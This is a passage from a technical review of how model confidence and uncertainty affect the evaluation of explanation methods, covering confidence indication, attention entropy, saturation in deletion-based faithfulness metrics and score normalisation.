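Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, looked at both faithfulness and stability. They used five types of model and four tabular datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, they measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the trees' outputs varied. For a neural network, they ran the same input 50 times with random parts of the network switched off. They then added noise to the inputs, removed values or shuffled features, and checked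 whether the ranking of important features stayed the same.

Explanations were less stable and less faithful where epistemic uncertainty was high, and an experiment with photographs of tomato leaves showed the same pattern. Explanations were only somewhat worse in the middle group than in the least uncertain group, but much worse in the most uncertain group. This supports dropping the most uncertain predictions more than it supports keeping only the most confident 10%.

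The argument also concerns epistemic uncertainty, which can be high even when confidence is high. If four versions of a model all give a probability of 0.5, the average confidence is 0.5 and the variance is zero. If three versions give 1.0 and the fourth gives 0.6, the average confidence is 0.9 but the variance is 0.03. On this measure, the more confident prediction has the higher epistemic uncertainty, so its explanation should be less reliable. For some models, Mikriukov and colleagues even took the uncertainty from a separate random forest trained on the same task. Their result therefore supports a confidence filter only to the extent that more confident predictions have lower epistemic uncertainty.

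### Heatmap focus in blood-cell images

*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) includes example images in which the heatmap is concentrated on the main object when the classifier is confident and scattered across the object and background when it is not. A few examples cannot show how common this pattern is, but a study of blood cells quantifies it.

In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to sort images of single cells into nine types and averaged their outputs. The ensemble classified about 99% of 3,205 test images correctly. They explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and measured the spread of each heatmap by its entropy, from 0 for a single bright pixel to 1 for an even spread. They report a correlation of 0.96 between the ensemble's confidence and the focus of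 its heatmaps.

The paper defines the 0.96 correlation in two ways. In a table, it is between the model's confidence and a focus score, described as the inverse of the heatmap's entropy. In the text, it is between accuracy and a score that combines confidence with focus. The text also reports a correlation of -0.91 between heatmap entropy and confidence, which is the clearer result.

Mehmood and colleagues state that they calculated this correlation from pooled individual images. That makes it more relevant to single predictions than a correlation between averages for the nine cell types, which could easily be this high even with no relationship between confidence and focus within any type. But 3,205 overstates the amount of evidence, because the images came from only 16 patients and images from the same patient are not independent. Mehmood and colleagues therefore present the correlations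 as descriptions of this dataset, without a significance test.

Pooling also doesn't remove the differences between cell types. Among correct predictions, the average heatmap entropy was 0.32 for basophils and 0.48 for lymphocytes, although the ensemble recognised almost every cell of both types. Basophils have distinctive granules, whereas the model has to recognise lymphocytes mainly by the texture of the nucleus. A compact heatmap may therefore reflect a compact feature. Separate correlations for each cell type would help settle this, but the paper's breakdown by type lists entropy without confidence.

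There are other reasons not to put much weight on the exact value. The ensemble's confidence was above 0.99 on most images, while heatmap entropy varied considerably between cell types, so it is hard to see how confidence could track entropy so closely. The error counts are also inconsistent. According to the paper, the heatmap focused on the wrong area in 1.5% of the test images, which would be about 48, but its analysis of these failures covers 110.

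Even if the correlation of 0.96 held up, it would describe how focused the heatmaps are, not how faithful they are to the model. A heatmap can be concentrated on a part of the cell that had no effect on the output. Mehmood and colleagues accept this, and describe Grad-CAM as an indicator of plausibility that cannot show how the model reached its prediction. They also asked three pathologists to rate 150 heatmaps, 15 of them for wrong predictions. In 6 of those 15, the heatmap left the pathologist's trust in the prediction unchanged or increased it. To test faithfulness, researchers would have to remove the highlighted regions and compare the effect on confident and unconfident predictions.

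### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

The claim that models reason more consistently when confident matters most for tests of stability. A typical test replaces a few words in a text with synonyms and checks whether the attribution stays the same. If the attribution changes but the predicted class does not, researchers often conclude that the explanation method is unreliable. Ju and colleagues point out that the model may have switched to different evidence, in which case a faithful attribution should change.

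Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a two-part model. The first part selects 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second classifies the sentence from those words alone, so we know which words it used. They then searched for synonym replacements that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Even counting synonyms as the same word, the new selection had no words in common with the old one in 31.8% of sentences when they replaced 10% of the words, and in 50.5% when they replaced 20%. These were deliberately chosen worst cases, but they show that the same prediction can rest on entirely different words.

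One remedy Ju and colleagues propose is excluding low-confidence predictions because, they say, a model's reasoning becomes more random as its uncertainty grows. They cite an overview of calibration to support this, but a model can be well calibrated without reasoning consistently.

Ju and colleagues didn't test the proposal experimentally, although their two-part model was well suited to checking whether the selected words changed less often when the model was confident. Mikriukov and colleagues found that explanations were less stable under high epistemic uncertainty, which fits the idea, but their results don't establish whether the model or the explanation method caused the instability.

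The proposal may help because confident answers tend to be more stable. An unsure model is close to the boundary between two answers, so a small change in the input can change its answer. But the evidence behind a confident answer isn't necessarily stable. In the review with ten words of praise, a model that selects two words could pick a different pair after every small edit and remain certain throughout. Redundancy could make the choice of evidence especially unstable at high confidence, so a bad stability score on a confident prediction may still be caused by the model rather than the explanation method.

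### Fairer comparisons between models

Some researchers who compare image classifiers give fairness as the remaining reason for the filter. An unsure model may have found little evidence for an explanation to show, so its explanations score badly because the model is weak at the task. Suppose explanations for two models score 0.8 on confident predictions and 0.4 on unconfident ones. Model A is confident about 90% of the test set and model B about 50%. A's explanations average 0.76 over the full test set and B's only 0.60, although they are equally good at each confidence level. Both average 0.8 when only confident predictions are counted.

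This correction is needed only if explanation scores depend on confidence. It also works poorly if B is badly overconfident, because many of its weaker predictions will then pass the filter.

Whether to make the correction depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher who wants to know which model design is easier to explain has good reason to remove the effect of B's uncertainty. A hospital choosing between the two models may not, because its doctors will see explanations for all the predictions, including the half on which B has low confidence. For the hospital, 0.60 is the more useful figure.

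## Predicting a model's confidence from its explanation

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal a model's confidence, rather than using that confidence to choose which explanations to score. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) call this property confidence indication in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They assume that a confident model has recognised a pattern typical of one class, so the words in that pattern should have high scores for the predicted class and very negative scores for the others. If the model is unsure, it has recognised no such pattern, and no word should score highly for any class.

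The review "Superb acting, dreadful plot" is an exception to the second half of this assumption, because both cues have strong scores but the confidence is 0.5. The test can still handle such a review, because the two scores cancel out when it adds them up.

### From word scores to confidence

Let $\omega_{j,c}$ be the attribution score of word $j$ for class $c$. With two classes, the saliency distance between the predicted class $k$ and the other class $o$ is

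$$SD = \sum_j \left(\omega_{j,k} - \omega_{j,o}\right)$$

With more classes, Atanasova and colleagues use the largest, smallest and average difference between the predicted class and the others. A logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, then predicts the model's confidence from these distances. If $p_i$ is the actual confidence in prediction $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the regression's estimate, the result of the test is the mean absolute error:

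$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

A low error means that the explanations reveal confidence well. Take the four-word review "Slow but deeply moving", which a classifier labels positive with a confidence of 0.92. The scores are invented:

| Word | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | -0.5 | 0.5 | -1.0 |
| but | 0.1 | -0.1 | 0.2 |
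| deeply | 0.4 | -0.4 | 0.8 |
| moving | 1.0 | -1.0 | 2.0 |

The differences add up to a saliency distance of 2.0. If the fitted curve is $\hat p = 1/(1+e^{-SD})$, the estimated confidence is 0.88 and the error is 0.04. For a second review with a distance of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.70, the estimate is 0.60 and the error is 0.10. The mean absolute error over the two reviews is 0.07.

### Results for nine explanation methods

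Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on three datasets: film reviews, tweets labelled by sentiment, and e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained three kinds of network on each dataset: a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of words; an LSTM, which reads a text word by word; and BERT, a Transformer, which relies on attention. They trained five versions of each network with different random seeds.

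They compared Shapley sampling, LIME, occlusion and three gradient methods. A gradient method produces a list of numbers for each word, which they reduced to one score either by averaging or by taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). Counting both versions of each gradient method, they tested nine methods, plus random scores as a baseline.

BERT was very confident in almost every prediction, so the regression could get a low error by always predicting the average confidence. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the test after duplicating low-confidence training examples until each confidence interval, such as 0.5 to 0.6, contained the same number of examples. On e-SNLI, the error before this change was 0.071 for Shapley sampling and 0.087 for random scores. Afterwards the difference was much clearer, with errors of 0.158 and 0.276.

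The results for BERT on tweets show how confidence indication can conflict with faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues masked progressively more words, from none to all, starting with the highest-scoring, and calculated the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means that performance fell faster, so the explanation is more faithful.

| Method | Confidence error | Confidence error after balancing | Faithfulness area (low is good) |
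| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley sampling | 0.073 | 0.169 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 0.084 | 0.232 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.085 | 0.247 | 52.2 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.085 | 0.237 | 55.5 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.086 | 0.252 | 37.0 |
| Random scores | 0.092 | 0.260 | 56.5 |

Confidence was easiest to predict from Shapley sampling's explanations, but these were only slightly more faithful than random scores. Gradient × input with the L2 norm was the most faithful method, but its explanations revealed almost nothing about confidence. A gradient method came first or second for every combination of network and dataset on the average of five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotations. Gradient methods also took far less computation than Shapley sampling, which needed about 260 times as much on the tweets.

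Atanasova and colleagues expected explanations from Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion to predict the model's confidence well, because these methods calculate their scores from changes in the model's output. But these methods did not have an advantage in every case. With the CNN on film reviews, LIME and occlusion had errors of 0.128 and 0.130, about the same as most gradient methods, while averaged gradient × input had the lowest error, 0.071.

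Because of this split, confidence indication cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Someone who chose an explanation method for BERT on tweets by confidence error alone would pick one that is poor at identifying the words BERT's predictions depend on.

### Revealing confidence without finding the right words

The saliency distance is a sum over words, so it does not depend on which word has which score. For any reordering $\pi$ of the words, with $d_j$ as the difference for word $j$,

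$$\sum_j d_{\pi(j)} = \sum_j d_j$$

Swapping the scores of "slow" and "moving" in the example leaves the distance at 2.0, the estimated confidence at 0.88 and the error at 0.04, but the explanation now presents "slow" as the main reason for a positive prediction.

The swap makes the explanation unfaithful. Suppose the original differences are each word's true contribution to the log-odds, which start at 0.44 before any words are added. Deleting "moving", the original explanation's top word, reduces the confidence from 0.92 to 0.61, for a comprehensiveness of 0.31. The shuffled explanation ranks "slow" first, and deleting that word raises the confidence to 0.97, for a comprehensiveness of -0.05. The same argument holds for more than two classes, as long as the shuffle keeps each word's scores for all the classes together.

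Some methods even reveal confidence by construction. Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and on the baseline $b$:

$$\sum_j \omega_{j,c} = f_c(x) - f_c(b)$$

Substituting this into the saliency distance gives

$$SD = \bigl[f_k(x) - f_o(x)\bigr] - \bigl[f_k(b) - f_o(b)\bigr]$$

If the outputs are logits and the model favors neither class on the baseline, the second bracket is zero and the distance equals the gap between the two logits. The softmax function converts that gap exactly into the confidence, so a regression could predict confidence with zero error regardless of how the explanation scores individual words. In practice, a model may favor one class even on an empty input, and with three classes, a few summary numbers may not be enough to recover the softmax.

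This probably explains much of Shapley sampling's success. The method averages over random orderings of the words, but the changes in output along any one ordering already add up to the right total. A single ordering therefore predicts the model's confidence as well as a thousand would, although its scores for individual words may be very inaccurate.

The same reasoning could explain the odd result for the CNN. In a network made only of linear layers, ReLU functions (which set negative values to zero) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value), the gradient × input values add up to the output, apart from constant terms. Averaging the values for each word preserves this total up to a scale factor, while the L2 norm discards their signs and so loses it. On film reviews, the error was 0.071 with averaging and 0.130 with the L2 norm, although both used the same gradients.

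### Training a model to reveal its confidence

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, turned confidence indication into a training objective. Their BERT-based model gives an answer and scores every sentence in a document as possible evidence for it. An extra layer receives the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of the sentence scores and predicts the model's confidence. Training then penalises the difference between this estimate and the actual confidence:

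$$\mathcal{L}_{CI} = |p - \hat p|$$

The researchers used three datasets from the ERASER benchmark: FEVER (checking claims), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and film reviews. In the table below, the confidence gap is the average difference between the model's confidence and the score of its top sentence. The other columns give F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) for the model's answers and for agreement with the sentences human annotators chose. Each cell compares ordinary training with training that included the extra objective.

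| Dataset | Confidence gap | Answers (F1) | Chosen sentences (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 0.10 → 0.05 | 89.3 → 87.9 | 93.9 → 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 0.05 → 0.04 | 71.0 → 70.6 | 78.3 → 78.1 |
| Film reviews | 0.12 → 0.05 | 87.4 → 89.9 | 73.8 → 74.3 |

The gap shrank on all three datasets, which is unsurprising because the training targeted a closely related quantity. Answers and explanations both improved only on film reviews, and the gain for explanations there was within the variation between training runs.

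Training can also reduce the penalty by changing the model's confidence instead of its explanation. For one positive film review, adding the extra objective switched the model's answer from "negative" to "positive", each with a confidence of 0.99, but the model still selected the same sentence. The change happened to correct the answer, but it did not make the explanation more informative.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested the models on MultiRC with the document removed, leaving only the question and the proposed answer. The ordinary model still scored 59.4, while the model with the extra objective fell to 49.7. They take this as a sign that the objective made the model rely more on the document and less on shortcuts in the question.

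The shuffling argument applies to the objective too, since the four statistics stay the same if the scores move to different sentences. The model had to learn from human annotations which sentences to choose. Without them, adding the objective changed agreement from 56.1 to 57.5 on FEVER, from 34.8 to 25.4 on MultiRC and from 50.0 to 60.0 on film reviews, all well below the results with annotations.

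### The spread of attention weights

The same test does not work for attention weights without modification. Each word has one attention weight regardless of class, so $\omega_{j,k} - \omega_{j,o} = 0$ for every word and the saliency distance is always zero. Dropping the subtraction does not help, because the weights then sum to one for every input. In both cases, the regression can only predict the same confidence for every input.

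The spread of the weights does vary, and entropy measures it as it does for class probabilities. For four words, weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59, while equal weights have the maximum, 1.39. Shuffling the weights among the words doesn't change the entropy, so entropy has the same weakness as the saliency distance.

There is also no mathematical reason for concentrated attention to mean high confidence. Suppose all the words in a review have the same internal representation $h$. The attention layer outputs $\sum_j \alpha_j h = h$ whatever the weights are, so the model is equally confident whether its attention is on one word or spread over all of them. Even if concentration and confidence are related, it is unclear whether the relationship is positive or negative. *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, suggests that nearly uniform weights may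 mean the model found nothing useful, but also speculates that high entropy, meaning more evenly spread weights, may go with success.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, found a correlation of -0.19 between a language model's attention entropy and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, over 97,995 tokens. The model was slightly more confident when its attention was more spread out, but attention entropy accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the entropy of its predictions. The researchers averaged the weights over the attention heads (parallel sets of weights) in one layer, so individual heads could correlate more strongly with confidence.

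*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) offers a reason for such a weak link. In the translation models it studied, later layers receive the attention-weighted average but aren't directly told how widely the weights were spread, so the output probabilities may not reflect that spread. Calibration was usually worse when attention entropy was high. In an English–Vietnamese model, for example, calibration error was 13.0% with high entropy and 9.0% with low. One German–English model showed the opposite over all its predictions, with an error of 2.3% with high entropy and 3.8% with low. But among its predictions with a confidence between 0.8 and 1.0, the error was 5.9% with high entropy and 3.9% with low. Spread-out attention may therefore be a reason to distrust a confident prediction, which is different from being a sign that the model is unsure. *Uncertainty-Aware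 Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (2018) proposes modeling this uncertainty by giving each attention weight a variance that depends on the input.

Attention has had more success at predicting whether an answer is correct. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, averaged a measure of attention spread over all heads in five language models. Attention tended to be more spread out for wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, this measure would identify the right one about 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the entropy of the output probabilities and 50% for chance. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained a logistic regression on how concentrated each head's attention was, which would identify the right answer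 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

These results don't show that attention reveals confidence, because if attention predicts correctness better than the output probabilities do, it must contain information that those probabilities lack. In the brain-scan examples in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), the heatmaps tended to concentrate on the tumour when the classifier was confident and right, and to scatter when it was wrong. But the wrong predictions also had high entropy, so these examples also don't show whether the heatmaps vary with confidence or with correctness.

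Translation researchers had already tried using attention as a confidence score. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, improved a translation system by using such a score to filter its training data, although the score correlated only weakly with human judgements. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) describes a case where the score failed. An output suspiciously similar to its source sentence scored 95% because each output word attended neatly to one input word. A penalty for similarity reduced the score to 25%.

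### Explanations that guarantee a minimum confidence

Another approach builds a confidence requirement into the explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) point out in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* that it guarantees no more confidence than the class prediction requires. In one of their examples, a petal width of 1.9 is enough to guarantee that a small model classifies an iris as setosa. The model's confidence is either 99.3% or 95.3%, depending on the petal length, so the explanation guarantees only 95.3%.

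To get a stronger guarantee, Chagas and colleagues start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time. After each removal, a solver searches every possible combination of values for the removed features and finds the lowest confidence the model could have. If this is below the required level, they put the feature back. A single pass leaves no unnecessary features, because a set that fails the requirement will still fail after losing more features. The result may not be the shortest possible explanation.

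They tested the method on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. They used 100 examples per class from each of four datasets. The strictest setting required 75% of the original log-odds. The table shows averages for examples the model classified as positive.

| Dataset (number of features) | Model's confidence | Ordinary guarantee | Ordinary length | Stricter guarantee | Stricter length |
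| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.81 | 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.86 | 0.84 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.25 | 0.89 | 19.12 |

On Spambase, a dataset for detecting spam, the model's average confidence was 0.92, but an ordinary explanation guaranteed only 0.52, barely enough to determine the class. Raising the guarantee to 0.89 took about six more features. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because six is only about 10% of the 57 features. But the stricter explanations were 38% longer than the originals on Adult, 44% longer on Spambase and more than twice as long on Mushroom. For 1% to 34% of examples, depending on the dataset and class, the method found an equally short explanation with a better guarantee.

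Unlike the saliency distance, this guarantee depends on which features the explanation contains, and it may not hold for a different set. It gives a lower limit on the model's confidence, not an estimate of its confidence in the case at hand. The limit may be stricter than necessary because the solver considers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in practice. Some of the extra features may be needed only for those combinations.

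## How confidence changes the scores of explanation tests

When a faithfulness test removes part of the input, the change in the model's probability depends on which part is removed and how confident the model was initially. An explanation method can therefore score differently on confident and unconfident predictions even if it explains both equally well.

### Saturation

With two classes, let $z$ be the gap between the two logits, known as the log-odds. The probability of the predicted class and its slope are

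$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = p(1-p)$$

The slope is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so the same small loss of evidence lowers a probability of 0.6 about 24 times as much as a probability of 0.99.

Suppose one word in a review adds 2 to the log-odds of the model's prediction, and an explanation correctly ranks it first. If the log-odds start at 5, deleting the word lowers the predicted probability from 0.993 to 0.953. If they start at 1, the probability drops from 0.731 to 0.269 and the model changes its answer. Comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is 0.04 for the confident prediction and 0.46 for the less confident one, although the explanation was right both times.

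### Confident predictions have further to fall

The effect reverses when a test removes all the evidence. If the model gives an empty input a probability of 0.5, a prediction that starts at 0.993 can fall by 0.493, but one that starts at 0.731 can fall by only 0.231. The table shows how far each probability falls as the test removes more of the evidence.

| Evidence removed | Fall from log-odds of 5 | Fall from log-odds of 1 |
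| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 40% | 0.041 | 0.085 |
| 60% | 0.113 | 0.132 |
| 80% | 0.262 | 0.181 |
| 100% | 0.493 | 0.231 |

The unsure prediction falls further than the confident one until about two thirds of the evidence is deleted, after which the confident one falls further. Over the first three rows, the average drop is 0.086 for the unsure prediction and 0.055 for the confident one. Over all five rows, the confident prediction has the larger average drop, 0.184 compared with 0.134. Studies differ in how much evidence they delete, and that choice alone could determine whether explanations seem to get better or worse as confidence rises.

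Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also give opposite results. If a rationale holds 60% of the evidence, keeping only the rationale lowers the predicted probability by 0.041 for the confident prediction and 0.085 for the unsure one, so by sufficiency it looks better on the confident prediction. Deleting it lowers the probability by 0.113 and 0.132, respectively, so by comprehensiveness it looks worse on the confident prediction.

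The model's initial confidence also limits sufficiency scores, because the predicted probability sometimes rises when only the rationale is left, but it cannot exceed 1. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a film review that a model rates positive with a probability of 0.6. With only the words "the greatest family-oriented", the probability rises to 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2. If the probability had started at 0.99, it could have risen by at most 0.01, and sufficiency could not have fallen below -0.01.

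These effects appear in real evaluations. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) explained 300 detections from each of two sets of driving videos. The test deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and plots the detector's response, which is its confidence multiplied by how well its box overlaps the original one. A smaller area under the curve is taken to mean that the explanation is more faithful. The average area rose from 0.083 for the least confident third of detections to 0.200 for the most confident third in one dataset, and from 0.039 to 0.161 in the other, which makes explanations of more confident detections look less faithful.

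But a curve that starts higher has more area under it. The rank correlation between the area and the starting response was 0.70 in one dataset and 0.82 in the other. Dividing each group's average area by its average starting response removes most of the rise. The resulting ratios are 0.25 and 0.27 in the first dataset and 0.17 and 0.22 in the second. A second explanation method showed the same dependence, so the test is probably the cause.

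Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found no consistent direction in the relationship between confidence and explanation scores. They studied models that choose among options described in text, and correlated each decision's probability with the area under its deletion curve. For one model on Portuguese requests, the correlation was -0.38, so explanations scored better on confident decisions. After further training, the same model's correlation was +0.25. For two models tested in English, the correlations were -0.13 and +0.09.

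### Gradient attributions

Saturation shrinks the gradient of the probability, which with two classes is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. This factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the words' ranking or the look of a heatmap rescaled for display. But it does shrink the raw scores, which matters for any test that compares them between predictions. Atanasova and colleagues' test of confidence indication assumes that words get higher scores when the model is confident, but gradients of the probability tend to be smallest in that case.

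With more classes, the ranking can change too. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the probability of class $c$ with respect to an input $x$:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

This expression includes the gradients of all the logits, so it can rank words differently from the gradient of $z_c$ alone.

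Using the logit avoids the vanishing gradient, but adding the same input-dependent quantity to every logit changes the logits' gradients without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the classifier's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities did not change.

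The log-odds of the predicted class avoid both problems, because a shift common to all logits cancels out and the factor $p(1-p)$ disappears. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes a similar argument about tracing a language model's predictions to its training data. Gradients of the usual training loss shrink in proportion to $1-p$, but gradients of the log-odds do not.

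Researchers disagree on which output works best in practice. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for integrated gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether attributions find a trigger planted in the input, reports instead that Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with logits. Saturation may sometimes even help integrated gradients. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes that the factor $p(1-p)$ can reduce the influence of gradients from the saturated part of the path.

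Changing the output doesn't help if the saturation is inside the network. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes networks built to process strings of letters, with a setting that controls how saturated their internal gates are. Raising the setting from 4 to 8 increased accuracy from 90.1% to 100%, but the share of blank heatmaps from LRP rose from 0.2% to 42.1%. Half of that increase came after accuracy had reached 100%.

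### Log-odds and normalised scores

Perturbation tests can use log-odds too, so that losing 2 units of evidence counts as 2 at any confidence. Log-probabilities, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, don't fix saturation near 1. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, which falls from 0.4 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.01 at 0.99. That is a 40-fold drop, compared with a 24-fold drop in the slope of the probability itself.

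Using log-odds removes saturation, but a confident prediction still has further to fall than an uncertain one. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) correct for this difference in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They scored human-written rationales on six datasets, and the scores depended heavily on the model. On five of the datasets, the rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than with logistic regression or a random forest. The scores could also keep changing during training after accuracy had settled.

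Their remedy is to divide by the null difference, which is how far the probability falls when the model gets an empty input:

$$N = p_c(x) - p_c(\varnothing), \qquad \text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{N}, \qquad \text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{N}$$

Both scores are limited to between 0 and 1, and higher is better. One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is empty, and the model classifies an empty input as harmless. That empty rationale therefore seems almost perfectly sufficient without normalisation, but after normalisation, rationales for harmless comments are barely more informative than no rationale.

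Normalising probabilities does not remove the effect of saturation, however, and can make it more visible. Here are four ways to score the removal of 60% of the evidence from the two predictions in the earlier table:

| Score | Log-odds start at 5 | Log-odds start at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in probability | 0.113 | 0.132 |
| Fall in probability, normalised | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Fall in log-odds | 3.0 | 0.6 |
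| Fall in log-odds, normalised | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two predictions get the same score only in the last row. The columns could also describe two models given the same review, with the first model's log-odds always five times the second's. The models would rely on the same words in the same proportions and differ only in confidence, but their explanations would get different scores in three of the four rows.

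Normalised log-odds also have drawbacks. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 counts as much as a fall from 0.75 to 0.23, although few users would care about the first. Computing log-odds also requires exact probabilities. Brom and Weigang tested a commercial model that rounds probabilities to two decimals, and it returned 1.00 for 71% to 79% of full requests. The unrounded probability could be anything from 0.995 up, so the log-odds could be anything above 5.3. And if a model gives an empty input nearly the same probability as the full one, the score is divided by a number close to zero.

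The null difference also does not reflect how a model distributes its reliance over the input. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models with four features each. Both output 1 on the full input and 0 on an empty one, but the first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Perfect attributions get an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, and dividing by the null difference changes neither score.

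Edin and colleagues therefore search for the deletion orders with the highest and lowest possible scores for each model and input, and rescale:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

On one set of short restaurant reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be good for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling the scores often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On news articles, the rank correlation between models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after rescaling was only 0.25. The ranking of explanation methods within a model changed much less, with a correlation of 0.90. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw scores across models.

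With normalisation, a perfect ranking scores 1 at any confidence, but an imperfect ranking's score can still vary with confidence. For example, if three words hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the evidence and an explanation ranks the most important word second, its normalised score is 0.69 when the log-odds start at 5, but 0.51 when they start at 1. The search is also slow, taking about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

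### Random baselines and ranks

A remedy that needs less computation is to compare each score with that of random explanations at the same confidence level. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) normalises scores as Carton and colleagues do, then divides them by the score of a random baseline, so a result above 1 is better than chance.

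Saturation also affects this ratio. With the same three words, deleting the most important one lowers the confident prediction by 0.113, while deleting one at random lowers it by 0.045. For the unsure prediction, the drops are 0.132 and 0.072. The explanation scores 2.5 times the random baseline on the confident prediction and 1.9 times on the unsure one, although it picked the most important word both times.

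Ranks are safer because the sigmoid preserves order. A word that contributes more to the log-odds also contributes more to the probability, however small the difference. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) measures how often a real explanation scores better than a random one for the same input. Brom and Weigang split short texts into at most eight parts and compare an explanation's ranking of the parts with every possible ranking. On this measure, explanations were slightly better on more confident decisions in all four cases with an openly available model, but in only one of four with the commercial model. They conclude that confidence is not a useful way to select faithful explanations.

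Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, also switched to a rank-based measure after finding that saturation distorted deletion scores for deepfake detectors. With the new measure, the faithfulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps correlated at 0.94 with how well a detector recognised each type of fake. This correlation involves a detector's skill on a whole group of images, not its confidence in a single one.

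Ranks don't show how large the differences are, though. An explanation that beats every alternative slightly gets the same score as one that beats them by a wide margin. Rounding can also turn small differences into ties, especially near a probability of 1.

### Fixing how much of the input is kept

The tests so far delete whole words in order of importance. Soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead blank out each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. The soft versions use the scores themselves rather than only their order, and were meant to produce less unnatural inputs.

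Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that soft sufficiency favours explanation methods with high average scores because they keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while attention weights and four gradient-based methods kept between 17 and 21. Random scores also had a higher soft sufficiency (0.132) than the other five methods (0.052 to 0.089).

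Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $t$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = t$$

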